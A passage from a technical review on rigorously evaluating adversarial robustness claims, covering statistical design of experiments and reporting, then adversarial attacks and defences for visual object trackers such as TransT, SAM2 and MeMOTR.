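Repeating the baseline solves only part of this problem. With a very precise baseline score, the chance that all five variants beat it falls to 1/32, but the chance that at least one does rises to 31/32, and the best still leads by 1.16σ on average. To remove the effect of selection, the researchers have to train the winning variant again. If that variant has no real effect, its expected lead in the new runs is zero.

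### Tuning on separate data

Tuning is also a form of selection, so it needs its own images. A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the training images (whole recordings, if the data are videos).
2. Use these held-out images to choose the loss weight, weight decay, checkpoint and other settings, with the same number of trials for the baseline as for the proposed method.
3. Retrain both chosen configurations with new seeds.
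4. Run the final attack on the test images, and do not change the configurations afterwards.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. Held-out images prevent researchers from choosing a configuration just because it suits the test images, but the winning network may also have had a lucky random seed, which helps it on any images. Someone who deploys that particular network will benefit from the seed, but the advantage is not evidence about the method, because other people will train with other seeds.

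In step 2, the researchers can use an attack that takes little compute to eliminate poor configurations. They should then compare the best few again with a stronger attack, because otherwise tuning may select configurations that mask their gradients.

### One factor at a time or a crossed grid

The most common sensitivity analysis starts from one setting and changes a single factor at a time. A crossed grid instead measures every combination of the chosen values. The table below uses invented numbers to show a method's gain in points for two networks and two training lengths.

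| | 50 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | +3 | +2 |
| Network B | +2 | −4 |

Researchers who start from network A with 50 epochs and change one setting at a time measure a gain of +3 at the start, +2 with network B and +2 with 200 epochs. They would probably conclude that the gain is stable. Each change lowers the gain by 1 point, so if the effects added up, the gain for network B with 200 epochs would be +1. In the crossed grid, it is −4. This could happen if the baseline needs 200 epochs to train properly on network B, so that its score after 50 epochs is too low.

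The grid's four measurements also estimate both average effects as precisely as six measurements made by changing one factor at a time. Suppose each measured gain has an error variance of v. Changing one factor at a time estimates the effect of the network from one difference, which has a variance of 2v. The grid has two such differences, one for each length of training, and their average has a variance of v. An average effect can mislead when the interaction is as large as it is here, but the grid at least shows the interaction.

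Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) give a real example, using ordinary test accuracy, in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*. They varied batch size and learning rate for three networks on three datasets. On average, changing either one alone explained almost none of the variation in accuracy (2% and 3%). When interactions were included, the shares rose to 15% for batch size and 19% for learning rate, because accuracy stayed high as long as the two increased together. Both shares are uncertain by 11 percentage points, and their formal test favoured an interaction by a factor of less than two, so the accuracy plots are more persuasive than the statistics.

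The drawback of a grid is its size. For k factors with m values each, a grid has m^k settings, while changing one factor at a time needs only 1 + k(m − 1). With four factors and three values each, a grid has 81 settings, while changing one factor at a time needs nine.

### Choosing ranges and spending the compute

The range of values tested for each setting should depend on the claim being made. For the perturbation budget, it should include the usual value and others that an attacker could plausibly use. For architecture, it should cover the kinds of network on which the method is supposed to work. For routine training settings, the values used in published papers are a good guide, such as the three weight decays in the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues reviewed. The range for the loss weight is too short if the best value lies at either end.

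Attack strength differs from the other settings because a stronger attack's result replaces a weaker one's. A gain that vanishes when the attack takes more steps therefore does not hold "in half of the settings".

Training usually takes far more compute than testing, so factors that require retraining and factors that only change the test need separate compute budgets. An experiment with two networks, four loss weights and five seeds requires 40 training runs. Testing the trained models at three more perturbation budgets requires no further training, and a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget in one run.

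The researchers must also divide the training runs between settings and seeds. With 24 runs, they could compare two methods at 12 settings with one run per method, or at four settings with three runs per method. If the seed standard deviation is σ everywhere, seed noise gives the average gain a standard error of √(2σ²/12), or 0.41σ, under both plans. The first plan covers three times as many settings with the same precision for the average. But its standard error at each single setting is 1.41σ instead of 0.82σ, and without repeats the researchers can't tell seed noise from a real difference between settings. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the main setting several times and train once or twice at the others.

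When several variants share one baseline, the baseline should have more runs than each variant because its error affects every comparison. For a fixed total number of runs, the errors of the comparisons are smallest when the baseline has √k times as many runs as each of the k variants. With five variants, that is a little over twice as many.

Statistical modelling can reduce the number of runs further. Bell and colleagues trained networks at an initial sample of settings and fitted a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the result at untested settings and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. They then trained more networks at the settings that would reduce the total uncertainty most. Ordinary tuning searches for the best score and mostly samples settings near the best one, so it gives less reliable information about the rest of the range.

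One of Bell and colleagues' case studies compares two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, by the difference in their test accuracy at the same learning rate. SGD was ahead over a wide range of rates above about 0.001, and Adam was ahead below it. Almost all of the variation in this difference came from the learning rate. The comparison doesn't show which optimiser is better after tuning, since each may have a different best rate. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice matters little if the rate is suitable. Their whole project used 1,138 GPU hours and cost about $775, but adversarial training would cost several times as much for the same number of runs.

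### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis to examine many settings systematically. Steegen et al. (2016) note in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* that researchers make many arbitrary decisions when they prepare data. A multiverse analysis lists the reasonable options for each decision and repeats the analysis for every consistent combination of options.

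Steegen et al. use the example of two studies which reported that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity differently depending on whether they are single. The researchers had to decide, among other things, which days count as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether a woman who is dating one partner is single. Steegen et al. took most of their alternative choices from earlier papers by the same researchers. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the first study's data and 210 of the second's.

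The published effect was statistically significant in both studies, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.004. In the multiverse analysis, it was significant in seven of the 120 versions of the first study and 88 of the 210 versions of the second. A grid of the second study's p-values showed that the result depended mainly on how fertility and relationship status were defined. Most versions that counted women dating one partner as being in a relationship gave no significant effect. Steegen et al. concluded that future studies should ask about relationship status more precisely, which would remove one of the arbitrary decisions.

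A multiverse analysis of a robustness claim would calculate the gain for every reasonable combination of network, training recipe, loss weight and perturbation budget. It would exclude contradictory combinations, such as a penalty weight for a method without that penalty. It would also exclude clearly worse options, such as weak attacks, because, according to Steegen et al., varying a decision is uninformative when one option is unambiguously the most appropriate.

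The share of settings with a positive gain can be a misleading summary because it depends on which settings the researchers included. For example, adding ten very large budgets at which both models have 0% accuracy adds ten gains of zero and makes the method look harmless. According to *IPMAN* (2026), scholars tend to prefer using a multiverse to find out which decisions matter, rather than treating it as a collection of estimates, although the usual plots make those decisions hard to identify.

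Pooling can even reverse a comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined 7,561 ways of identifying the circuit, the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Pairs of analyses disagreed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for randomly chosen circuits, so the real circuits seemed less stable than random ones. But large random circuits touch every component of the network and always lead to the same conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement was 27% for real circuits and 42% for random ones. Similarly, researchers should examine a robustness gain for each network and budget before averaging.

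### The specification curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes a related method that adds a statistical test. The method includes only specifications (combinations of decisions) that are consistent with the theory, statistically valid and not redundant. The specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest, and marks below each one show which decisions produced it.

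Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson applied specification curve analysis to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Combining the options for five decisions, such as which storms to leave out, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them but was statistically significant in only 37.

They tested whether this pattern could arise by chance by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and computing all 1,728 estimates again. They did this 500 times. At least 37 estimates were significant in 425 of the shuffled datasets, so chance could easily have produced the real result. Even the agreement in sign had a p-value of 0.16, because all the specifications use the same storms and their errors tend to go in the same direction. In a second example, on racial discrimination in hiring, 85 of 90 estimates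 were significant, and the test gave a p-value below 0.002.

A robustness paper can use the same test by shuffling the labels "proposed" and "baseline" among training runs:

1. Train each method several times at every training setting, and attack every network at all the chosen budgets.
2. Calculate a summary of the gains, such as their median.
3. Within each training setting, reassign the two labels at random, and keep all the results from one network together.
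4. Calculate the summary again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. Report how often the shuffled summary is at least as large as the real one.

Each network's results need to stay together because its scores at 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 are strongly correlated, so three positive gains from one pair of networks are not three independent pieces of evidence. The test also needs enough training runs. With three runs per method at a single training setting, there are only 20 ways to assign the method labels, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. Shuffling accounts for variation from the training seeds but not from the choice of test images, which still requires the paired or sequence-level methods described earlier.

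### Reporting checklists and compliance

Carlini and colleagues provide the most detailed checklist for robustness papers. They want authors to define a clear threat model, use adaptive attacks, report every attack setting and how they chose it, and release their code and the exact models they tested. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR 2018 defences as attacking them.

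They also recommend that the results table list an older defence with its accuracy under the strongest known attack. If a later paper reduced that accuracy from 99% to 80%, the table should give 80%. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. The checklist doesn't cover repeated training runs or a second architecture, probably because it is meant to expose broken defences rather than measure small improvements.

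*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) describes a common mistake that produces apparent gains in robustness. Researchers test a new defence only on existing attacks and find 90% accuracy, then compare this with the 10% that an older defence achieved against attacks designed to break it. The two figures come from different attacks, so the 80-point difference doesn't show which defence is better.

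The benchmarking study *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) identifies three recurring problems in attack evaluations: inconsistent models and metrics, library versions of attacks that have not been checked against the original code, and unequal amounts of computation. Papers therefore need to state each attack's library, settings and number of passes through the model.

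General machine-learning checklists cover more of the training process. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) lists items from language-processing conferences, including the number of training runs, the range of each hyperparameter, the number of search trials and the criterion for choosing among them. Readers can use the number of trials to estimate how much of a gain could come from choosing the best one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that authors should state their tuning procedure and apply it to the baselines too.

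The available evidence suggests that compliance is poor, although much of it is old or concerns machine learning in general:

- The defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated made up over half of the defence papers accepted at ICLR 2018, according to Carlini.
- Over half of the robustness papers that Risse and colleagues reviewed gave results at only one budget, as mentioned earlier.
- Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed supervised-learning papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference. Only 55% included a state-of-the-art baseline, and complete arguments for an algorithm's effectiveness were rare.
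- In answers to the NeurIPS 2019 checklist, the authors of 36% of papers said that error bars did not apply to their results, as *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports.
- *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites a survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences, none of which documented everything needed to reproduce the results.

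NeurIPS now requires authors to confirm that they have disclosed training details, error bars and computing resources. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* objects that authors fill in such checklists themselves and nobody verifies that the runs took place. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compared the checklist with the paper's text, but the comparison can't show whether the error bars come from real runs. Releasing the models is a better safeguard because anyone can attack them again.

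### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show one way to report results for a method that adds an auxiliary task with weight λ. A budget of 0 means clean images. Each score is the average of five training runs.

| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | λ = 0 (baseline) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Gain at λ = 0.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 80.9% | −0.5 (−1.1 to +0.1) |
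| A | 4/255 | 66.0% | 66.4% | 67.6% | 66.3% | +1.6 (+0.9 to +2.3) |
| A | 8/255 | 48.0% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 49.2% | +2.1 (+1.3 to +2.9) |
| A | 12/255 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.9% | 32.6% | +1.7 (+0.9 to +2.5) |
| B | 0 | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 81.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.1) |
| B | 4/255 | 68.1% | 68.2% | 68.3% | 66.0% | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |
| B | 8/255 | 50.4% | 50.2% | 49.9% | 47.7% | −0.5 (−1.4 to +0.4) |
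| B | 12/255 | 33.5% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 30.6% | −1.1 (−2.0 to −0.2) |

The notes under the table should contain the information that readers need to rule out the other explanations. For this example, they might include the following:

- The researchers chose λ = 0.1 on held-out images with network A at 8/255, then retrained every model with new seeds.
- They tried 12 configurations of the baseline and 12 of the proposed method.
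- An image counts as robust only if AutoAttack and an attack designed for the method both fail. The notes give the library, steps, restarts and losses.
- On network A at 8/255, the gain was 3.4 points after 20 attack steps, 2.2 after 100 and 2.1 under all attacks together. Doubling the steps again changed it by less than 0.1.
- The intervals include variation from both the seeds and the test images.

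These results would support a claim that the method adds about 2 points on network A between 4/255 and 12/255, with a possible small reduction in clean accuracy. They would not support a general claim, because the gain disappears on network B. The other columns show that no tested value of λ helps B at 8/255, so the missing gain there is probably not due to the researchers having chosen λ on network A. If a paper reported only the third row, readers would not see these limits.

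### Objections

Many researchers can't run a full grid, but smaller designs can still change several factors together. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a random sample when the full set is too large. Another option is to run half of the grid. With three factors of two values each, four of the eight combinations are enough to include every pair of values once, but the effect of each factor then can't be separated from the interaction of the other two. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites recent work which found that a few models with a good theoretical basis often give clearer results than a massive multiverse. For robustness, that could mean crossing only the factors that are likely to interact, such as architecture and loss weight. Researchers who can study only one network can still publish the result, as long as they limit the claim to that network.

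Running many settings gives researchers more results to choose from, which is a problem if they report only some of them. With 20 independent settings and no real effect, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 64%. Researchers can address this by naming the main setting and the ranges before the final runs, publishing every result, and testing the results jointly. They could still choose ranges that favour their method, but Simonsohn and colleagues argue that selecting a whole family of analyses without anyone noticing is harder than selecting a single one. Preregistration (publishing the plan in advance) does not replace the grid, because preregistering a single setting still leaves the results at other settings unknown.

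One perturbation budget is enough when the threat model specifies it, and Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't break the defence. But a threat model fixes only the norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge. A company that will deploy one trained network still needs a strong attack and enough test images, and if it chose that network from several candidates, it needs new images to estimate its accuracy. A paper that recommends a training method makes a broader claim, because its readers will use other networks, seeds and training recipes, none of which a threat model fixes.

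## Attack strength and architecture in visual tracking

A visual tracker relies on its earlier predictions, so an attack on one frame can affect later frames. The attacker can therefore choose which frames to perturb and whether to reuse an earlier perturbation, choices that don't exist for single images. Architecture also matters because some tracking attacks need outputs that only certain trackers produce.

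### How single-object trackers work

In single-object tracking, the user marks a target with a box in the first frame, and the tracker predicts a box in every later frame. Most trackers do this by comparing two crops. The template shows the target, usually as it appeared in the first frame. The search region is a larger crop of the current frame, centred on the last predicted position.

A Siamese tracker runs a crop of the target (the template) and a crop of the search region through the same network, then slides the template's features over those of the search region to find the best match. One such tracker, SiamRPN, considers many candidate boxes spread over the search region. Its classification output scores how likely each candidate is to contain the target, and its regression output gives each candidate a shift and a change of size. The tracker applies these changes to the highest-scoring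 candidate and returns the resulting box. A later version, DaSiamRPN, reduces the influence of similar-looking objects nearby.

Transformer trackers compare the crops with attention. TransT, the first of them, still has separate classification and regression outputs. MixFormer extracts and compares features in the same attention layers and predicts a single box directly. ROMTrack extends this design by carrying target features from the previous frame into the current one. A third family, the discriminative trackers DiMP and PrDiMP, builds a model that separates the target from its background and updates it during the video.

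The usual measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the area the two cover together. If two 100 × 100 pixel boxes are offset horizontally by 50 pixels, they share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so the IoU is 1/3. The mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the frames of each video and then over the videos. If a tracker averages 80% on a video of 100 frames and 20% on one of 1,000 frames, its mIoU is 50%, whereas averaging over all 1,100 frames at once would give about 25%.

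### Why errors last

An error in one frame moves the next search region. Suppose the search region is 300 pixels wide and an attack pushes each prediction 20 pixels further from a stationary target. After eight frames, the centre of the target is outside the search region, and the tracker may not find it again even if all later frames are clean. Trackers that update their template or memory can also store features of the wrong object.

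A simple model shows how this affects scores. If a tracker loses the target with probability p in each frame and never recovers, the average share of T frames in which it still follows the target is

(1 − p)·(1 − (1 − p)^T)/(pT).

Suppose a tracker under attack has a probability p of losing its target in each frame and never recovers. In a 300-frame video, it tracks the target for an expected 31% of frames if p is 1% and 52% if p is 0.5%, so a defence that halves p from 1% gains about 20 percentage points. In a 1,000-frame video, the same defence raises the share from 10% to 20%, a gain of only 10 points. Real trackers sometimes recover, but the measured gain can still depend on the length of the test videos.

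Attack strength in tracking includes several settings besides the perturbation budget ε:

- **Steps per frame.** An attacker who alters live video has time for only a few.
- **Frames attacked.** The attacker may perturb every frame, a few frames or only the first.
- **Carry-over.** An attack can start from the previous frame's perturbation, so that its effort accumulates over the video.
- **Patch area.** A patch attack may change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area such as a printed sign. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers a quarter of a 100 × 100 target but only 6% of a 200 × 200 one, so papers need to give the area relative to the target.

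The three tracking studies below vary the first three of these settings or ε itself, but not patch area.

### Seven trackers and four attacks

Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024), in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*, tested the seven trackers described above against four published attacks. Two are white-box attacks:

- **RTAA** reverses the classification labels, shifts and rescales the regression targets, and follows the gradient towards these false answers. It starts each frame from the previous frame's perturbation.
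- **SPARK** tries to reduce the overlap between the current prediction and the previous one. It adds up the perturbations of the last 30 frames and penalises large ones.

The other two do not use the tested tracker's gradients:

- **CSA** uses two networks trained to generate perturbations against SiamRPN++, another Siamese tracker. They lower the scores of the likeliest candidates and shrink the predicted box.
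- **The IoU attack** adds noise to the frame and adjusts it according to how far the tracker's box moves away from its earlier predictions.

The table shows average overlap, an average IoU, on the 180 test videos of GOT-10k. A dash means the attack could not be run on that tracker.

| Tracker | Type | Clean | CSA | IoU attack | SPARK | RTAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMTrack | Transformer | 72.9% | 71.6% | 59.7% | – | – |
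| TransT | Transformer | 72.3% | 67.9% | 53.2% | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| MixFormer | Transformer | 69.6% | 63.8% | 62.5% | – | – |
| PrDiMP | Discriminative | 64.5% | – | 58.5% | – | – |
| DiMP | Discriminative | 60.2% | – | 54.9% | – | – |
| SiamRPN | Siamese | 40.6% | 38.2% | 36.4% | 27.9% | 3.2% |
| DaSiamRPN | Siamese | 38.9% | 31.4% | 32.0% | 25.5% | 3.7% |

Ten of the 28 attack-tracker combinations are missing. SPARK and RTAA need both classification and regression outputs for a list of candidates, which only TransT and the two Siamese trackers provide. CSA perturbs the template and the search region, so it can't be applied to DiMP and PrDiMP, which don't use them.

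TransT keeps 53.2% under the black-box IoU attack but only 4.8% under the white-box attack RTAA, so black-box attacks alone would have made it look far more robust than it is. The black-box scores of MixFormer and ROMTrack could be just as misleading, and their lack of white-box results is not evidence that they are robust. An attacker with access to either network could still compute how its predicted box changes with the image and use that gradient for an attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues propose new white-box attacks on such trackers as future work.

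Missing combinations of tracker and attack also distort averages. ROMTrack averages 65.7% and TransT 34.9% over the attacks available for each, a difference of 31 points. Their averages differ by only 5 points over the two attacks tested on both trackers.

### Score after the attack or percentage drop

The IoU attack is the only one that ran on all seven trackers, and even there the ranking depends on how one measures robustness.

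| Tracker | Overlap after the IoU attack | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 62.5% | 7.1 | 10.2% |
| ROMTrack | 59.7% | 13.2 | 18.1% |
| PrDiMP | 58.5% | 6.0 | 9.3% |
| DiMP | 54.9% | 5.3 | 8.8% |
| TransT | 53.2% | 19.1 | 26.4% |
| SiamRPN | 36.4% | 4.2 | 10.3% |
| DaSiamRPN | 32.0% | 6.9 | 17.7% |

MixFormer has the highest score after the attack, SiamRPN loses the fewest points, and DiMP loses the smallest share of its original score. For someone choosing a tracker to use under this attack, the score after the attack matters most. SiamRPN starts so low that every transformer and discriminative tracker still scores well above it after the attack. The loss is more relevant to how the attack affects an architecture, although it partly reflects the tracker's original score.

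The paper's text does not always match these results. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues write that ROMTrack, TransT and MixFormer rank first, second and third in average overlap after both the IoU and CSA attacks. That ranking is correct for CSA, but after the IoU attack MixFormer is first and TransT is fifth, behind both discriminative trackers.

They also conclude that transformer trackers with stronger cross-attention (more thorough comparison of template and search region) are more robust. ROMTrack has stronger cross-attention than MixFormer. It loses a smaller share of its score under CSA (1.8% compared with 8.3%) but a larger share under the IoU attack, so which tracker is more robust depends on the attack. Two black-box attacks are too few to show an effect of cross-attention, and the networks also differ in many other ways, including their training.

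### The strongest attack changes with the test

RTAA damages TransT more than SPARK does on GOT-10k. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues found the opposite on VOT2022, another tracking benchmark, with TransT-SEG, a version of TransT that also predicts a mask of the target. When scored on boxes, TransT-SEG's expected average overlap fell from 0.299 to 0.058 under RTAA and to 0.012 under SPARK. When scored on masks, it fell from 0.500 to 0.067 under RTAA and to 0.011 under SPARK.

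The reversal could come from the tracker, the videos or the test procedure, since all three changed between these experiments. On GOT-10k, the tracker starts once and runs to the end of the video, whereas the VOT2022 procedure restarts it after each failure. Still, the reversal shows that testing only with the attack that was strongest in an earlier paper may give a score that is too high. On GOT-10k, using SPARK alone would have left TransT at 13.7% instead of 4.8%.

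The restarts also explain why TransT-SEG's accuracy on boxes rose from 0.472 to 0.495 under the IoU attack. Accuracy in VOT2022 is the average overlap while tracking is successful, and the share of each video tracked successfully fell from 0.772 to 0.569. The attack probably ended tracking early in the more difficult parts, which left easier frames in the average.

Whether trackers are evaluated on boxes or masks can also change which one loses more under attack. Under the IoU attack, expected average overlap on boxes falls by 18.8% for MixFormerM, a MixFormer with a second network for masks, and by 22.7% for TransT-SEG. On masks, it falls by 39.1% for MixFormerM and 33.2% for TransT-SEG.

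### Why a larger ε changed little

Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran both white-box attacks, RTAA and SPARK, on TransT with ε set to 2.55, 5.1, 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8 on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. Each attack took ten steps per frame, with a step size of 1 for RTAA and 0.3 for SPARK. On UAV123, a set of 123 videos filmed by a moving camera, RTAA did equal damage at the three largest values and less at the smaller ones. SPARK did the same damage at all five values, according to the figure's caption and the paper's discussion, though one sentence in the text suggests otherwise. RTAA did more damage than SPARK at every value except 2.55.

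The step sizes could explain these results. If each frame started without a perturbation, ten steps of RTAA could change a value by at most 10. This is below the ε limits of 10.2, 20.4 and 40.8, so RTAA would produce identical images at all three. Under the same assumption, SPARK could change a value by at most 3, so only the 2.55 limit could restrict it, and only slightly. These predictions fit the tracking scores very well.

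But both attacks carry perturbations over from earlier frames. Even if ε limited the total change, RTAA's perturbation could reach 20 in the second frame and 40 in the fourth, so all five budgets could limit the attack within five frames.

The paper's pseudocode allows much larger changes. For RTAA, it limits what each step adds to the image to ε, instead of limiting the total. Suppose ε is 10.2 and all steps push a value in the same direction. In the first frame, the steps add 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 10.2 each for the remaining six, for a total of 76.2. In later frames, the carried-over perturbation makes every step add the full 10.2, for a total of 102. For SPARK, ε limits each frame's own perturbation, but the attack adds up the perturbations of 30 frames, so even with ε = 2.55 the total could reach 76.5.

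Something like this seems to have happened with SPARK, judging by the images. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues measured structural similarity, or how alike two images look, between the clean and perturbed search regions in one video, and counted the frames in which it fell below 50%.

| ε | Strongly altered frames |
|---|---|
| 2.55 | 7 |
| 5.1 | 7 |
| 10.2 | 13 |
| 20.4 | 13 |
| 40.8 | 14 |

If SPARK could never change a value by more than 3, the count would be the same from 5.1 upwards, but it nearly doubles between 5.1 and 10.2. The total change in the seven frames at 2.55 must have been far larger than ε, because with the usual constants in the similarity formula, changing every value by at most 2.55 would leave a normally lit image with a similarity of about 90% or more.

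The step sizes therefore explain the results only partly, at best. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues suggest that adding earlier perturbations makes the attacks less sensitive to ε, which seems plausible for SPARK. RTAA may have done nearly all the damage it could by ε = 10.2, since it leaves TransT with almost no overlap on GOT-10k. The released code may also apply ε differently from the pseudocode. Reporting the largest change made to each frame would resolve much of this uncertainty.

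So the experiment is weak evidence that TransT is insensitive to perturbation size. Perturbation size did matter when the same researchers varied the noise limit of the IoU attack. ROMTrack's success score on UAV123 fell from 69.7% on clean video to 66.9%, 65.5% and 63.6% at limits of 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000. To save time, they allowed only ten steps in the final stage of this attack, so a longer search might have lowered all three scores. The attack also depends on its random starting point. Some videos were still unfinished after 48 hours, but after a restart from different noise, the evaluation moved on to the next video in under two hours.

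### Step size and effort against SAM2

Newer attacks are designed for newer trackers. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026) presents DistractAttack, an attack on SAM2. SAM2 is a segmentation model that keeps a memory of earlier frames and follows an object through a video after the user marks it in the first frame. DistractAttack runs the model on clean and perturbed video in parallel to find background regions that the model might mistake for the target. It then changes the video to weaken the target's mask, move the mask to those regions, and make the target's features resemble theirs.

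The attacker either adds the same perturbation to every frame, with a budget of 8/255, or changes only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255. On 104 clips of 100 frames, SAM2's mIoU fell from 83.6% to 42.0% when every frame was perturbed and to 7.6% when only the first was. The first-frame attack did far more damage with half the budget, probably because the first frame defines the target and stays in memory. In the whole-video attack, the attacker also has to find one perturbation that works on every frame.

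Step size had a large effect on the whole-video attack. Gebremedhin and colleagues report an average segmentation score of 87.2% on 100 other videos without an attack. After ten attack steps, the score was 66.5% with a step size of 1/255, 51.0% with 2/255 and 53.1% with 4/255. The smallest step size may have been the least effective because the attack starts from random noise, and ten steps of 1/255 are too few to move a pixel from one end of the allowed range (±8/255) to the other. With that step size, DistractAttack would have been the third strongest of the eight attacks in their main comparison, behind two with scores of 58.7% and 64.2%. They don't report testing step sizes for the competing attacks, so some of DistractAttack's lead could come from tuning.

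The number of steps mattered as well. The table shows mIoU, with the default settings in the first row.

| Setting | Whole video | First frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Default: 10 steps, ε of 8/255 (video) or 4/255 (frame) | 42.0% | 7.6% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 11.9% |
| 15 steps | 34.3% | 7.1% |
| ε = 16/255, 10 steps | 39.0% | 4.6% |

Adding five steps to the whole-video attack lowers the score more than doubling ε does. The attack has clearly not converged after ten steps, so 42.0% overstates the model's robustness. Doubling ε may again have a small effect because of the step size, since ten steps of 2/255 can't cross the larger budget.

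The results carry over well between versions of SAM2. Across the four model sizes, the whole-video attack left an mIoU of 38.7% to 42.0%. First-frame perturbations made for one SAM2-based tracker left 7.6% to 19.2% on others, including trackers with memories designed to resist confusion with similar objects. Changing the memory therefore gave limited protection, but these trackers all use the same trained SAM2 weights, so the experiment can't show how a tracker with a different backbone would respond.

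### Multi-object trackers

A multi-object tracker follows many people or vehicles at once and has to keep their identities apart. Many recent trackers represent each object by a vector, called a query, which they update and pass on from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two attacks on this mechanism. Query flooding creates false objects that use up the limited number of queries, and memory corruption makes each real object's query unlike its earlier values.

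In one example, an attack perturbed only the tenth frame. The tracker MeMOTR lost everyone in the scene and began tracking people again only at frame 25, although the frames in between were clean.

They tested five trackers at a budget of 8/255 and compared their attacks with older ones, including Daedalus, which produces many false detections. The table shows results for two of the trackers on MOT17 and the more crowded MOT20. The HOTA score measures how well a tracker detects objects and keeps their identities apart, and higher is better.

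| Attack | MeMOTR, MOT17 | MOTRv2, MOT17 | MeMOTR, MOT20 | MOTRv2, MOT20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 59.6 |
| Daedalus | 42.4 | 39.2 | 62.5 | 29.3 |
| Query flooding | 41.4 | 39.3 | 57.7 | 29.6 |
| Memory corruption | 41.6 | 46.8 | 37.7 | 56.7 |

On MOT20, MeMOTR is 33 points ahead of MOTRv2 under Daedalus and 19 points behind under memory corruption. A study that used only one of these attacks would have found a large difference between the architectures, but the choice of attack would have determined which looked more robust. Comparing each tracker's lowest score is safer and puts MeMOTR ahead, 37.7 to 29.3. The strongest attack on MeMOTR also depends on the dataset. Flooding and memory corruption are almost equally strong on MOT17 but 20 points apart on MOT20.

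Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for older kinds of tracker are ineffective against newer ones. Their results support this for some attacks, but MOTRv2 scores lowest under Daedalus on both datasets.

The number of attack steps can also change which attack is stronger. Simulations of physical interference with a camera compared blur caused by sound with coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic signals. On the tracker MOTR, the stripes were stronger after ten steps, lowering its score to 42.4 compared with 49.6 for blur, and were still slightly stronger after 50. After 100 steps, the blur was stronger, with a score of 39.9 compared with 41.1 for the stripes. The stripes became slightly less effective between 100 and 150 steps, which suggests that the attack did not keep its best result.

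### Defences and adaptive attacks

Bouzidi and colleagues tried three simple defences: random colour changes, added noise and image smoothing. They applied the defences to frames they had already perturbed, so the attack was not adaptive. The table shows HOTA on MOT17 for the flooding attack and the noise defence.

| Tracker | Clean | Attack | Attack, then noise | Gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
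| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 | +1.1 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 53.2 | +13.9 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 41.4 | 63.4 | +22.0 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 45.5 | 56.2 | +10.6 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 37.3 | 53.4 | +16.2 |

The noise restores 85% of what MeMOTR lost and 9% of what MOTR lost. These gains may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence. They could average the gradient over many noise samples, as Tramèr and colleagues did to defeat the noise-based detector described earlier.

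Gebremedhin and colleagues used the stricter test, recomputing their attack against each defended model. One defence, Robust-SAM, adapts part of the image encoder through adversarial training. The other gives less weight to low-confidence memories. Under the whole-video attack, mIoU rose from 42.0% to 51.5% with Robust-SAM, 47.6% with the memory defence and 53.2% with both. Together, the defences recovered 27% of the mIoU lost to that attack, but only 8% of the loss when the attacker perturbed the first frame.

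These smaller gains don't measure the effect of adaptive attacks, because the trackers, the defences and the attacks all differ between the two studies. Neither study tested the same defence against both perturbations made for the undefended tracker and an attack recomputed with the defence in place. If MeMOTR's 22-point gain fell to 5 points against the recomputed attack, most of the original gain would have come from the attacker not knowing about the noise. Both studies also give clean scores only for the undefended trackers, so how much the defences lower scores on ordinary video is unknown.

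## A person-tracking study read setting by setting

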